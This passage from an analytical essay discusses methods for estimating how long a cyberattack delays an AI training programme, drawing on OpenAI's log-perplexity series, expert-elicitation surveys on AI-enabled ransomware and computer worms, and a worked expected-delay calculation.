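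| 20 days of slack | The testers' schedule, dated before the discovery |
| The date without the attack | The project plan, and the record of overruns on earlier projects |

Checking results on a separate system matters because corrupted computers can all produce the same wrong answer, as the infected machines in the Fast16 case would have. Dated schedules help establish how much slack was planned, since people can easily come to believe afterwards that a plan had slack when it did not.

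One such record is now partly public. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* described log-perplexity, the main measure the company uses to track pre-training. It measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and lower values mean better predictions. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. Because OpenAI can calculate log-perplexity for any checkpoint, the company could compare a damaged run with the expected curve day by day, without waiting for a release.

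Outsiders cannot do the same with what OpenAI published, because the plot shows finished models and not the progress of a single run. The measure also covers only part of the work. Thezvi's main objections in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* are that it leaves out everything after pre-training, and that differences in data and in how models divide up text make companies hard to compare. According to the article, OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

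The published series also shows the risk of relying on a single measure. According to thezvi, it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. Someone with only this series might conclude that something had held OpenAI back for most of that time. In Epoch's September table, however, the same two models are 27 points apart. OpenAI had made its progress in later stages of training, which the series does not measure. A victim that changes its methods after an attack could create the same false impression, so the records have to cover every stage that leads to the milestone.

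### What experts can add

Without these records, analysts have to ask people who know how such projects run. The 2025 study of cyber risk shows how much experts' answers can differ. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated how much AI would help criminals who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers online and estimated again.

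The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage an attack does, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this may only be because a probability can't exceed one, while a quantity has no upper limit. A delay in days has no upper limit either, so experts will probably disagree widely about it too. Asking for the probability that the delay exceeds 60 days would bring their answers closer together, but part of that agreement would come from the limit on probabilities and would not make the answers more accurate.

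GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* finds that published estimates of the damage cybercrime already does each year vary widely, so disagreement about quantities extends beyond forecasts. Those estimates concern losses that happened, whereas estimating a delay also requires estimating how the programme would have progressed without the attack. Errors in either the actual or the hypothetical timeline affect the result.

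The width of an expert's range is a poor guide to how far to trust the expert. Ideally, experts would give a wider range when their best guess is far from everyone else's. For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between range width and distance from the group across that expert's estimates, where 1 would mean that the range always widened with distance. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. Those experts may have been right, since nobody knew the true values and the whole group could have been wrong, but a narrow range was not evidence that they were.

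The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play experts with different backgrounds. On probabilities, the simulated answers were within 6% of the human ones on average. On quantities, they were often lower, by up to 70%, and they differed less from one another. An analyst who used simulated experts to estimate a delay might therefore get a shorter estimate than a human panel would give, with less apparent uncertainty. Newer models may do better, but checking this would require testing them on delays that are already known.

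One technical point from the study changes the worked example. Murray and colleagues note that experts tend to report the most likely value, and that combining most likely values gives a misleading total when the uncertainty is lopsided. For quantities they use a distribution whose average is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. In the invented attack, these are 10, 30 and 90 days of corrupted work, so the average is about 37 days. At the original speed and with no slack, the expected delay is then 60 days, a week longer than the most likely one. The reason is that late discovery can add 60 days to the loss, while early discovery can save only 20. Someone who planned for many such attacks would want the average, and someone who was asked what probably happened in this one would give the 53.

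Experts may also agree on a total while disagreeing about its parts. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round. The groups broadly agreed on the order of magnitude of the economic damage, but not on how willing states would be to release such worms or how capable mid-level attackers were. A survey about a delay would do better to ask about each part separately. If one expert expects a late discovery and a fast recovery, and another expects the reverse, both may estimate two months, but their estimates would diverge once they learned the date of discovery.

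The same survey shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Experts and forecasters estimated when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of self-spreading attack code. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Halstead and Righetti collected the answers between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and write that both dates now look conservative, although they don't think AI has met their threshold yet. If a panel can revise a date by years within months, the difference between one year's forecast and the next is a poor measure of the delay caused by an attack in between. It is safer to ask the same people, on the same day, to forecast the date with the attack and without it.
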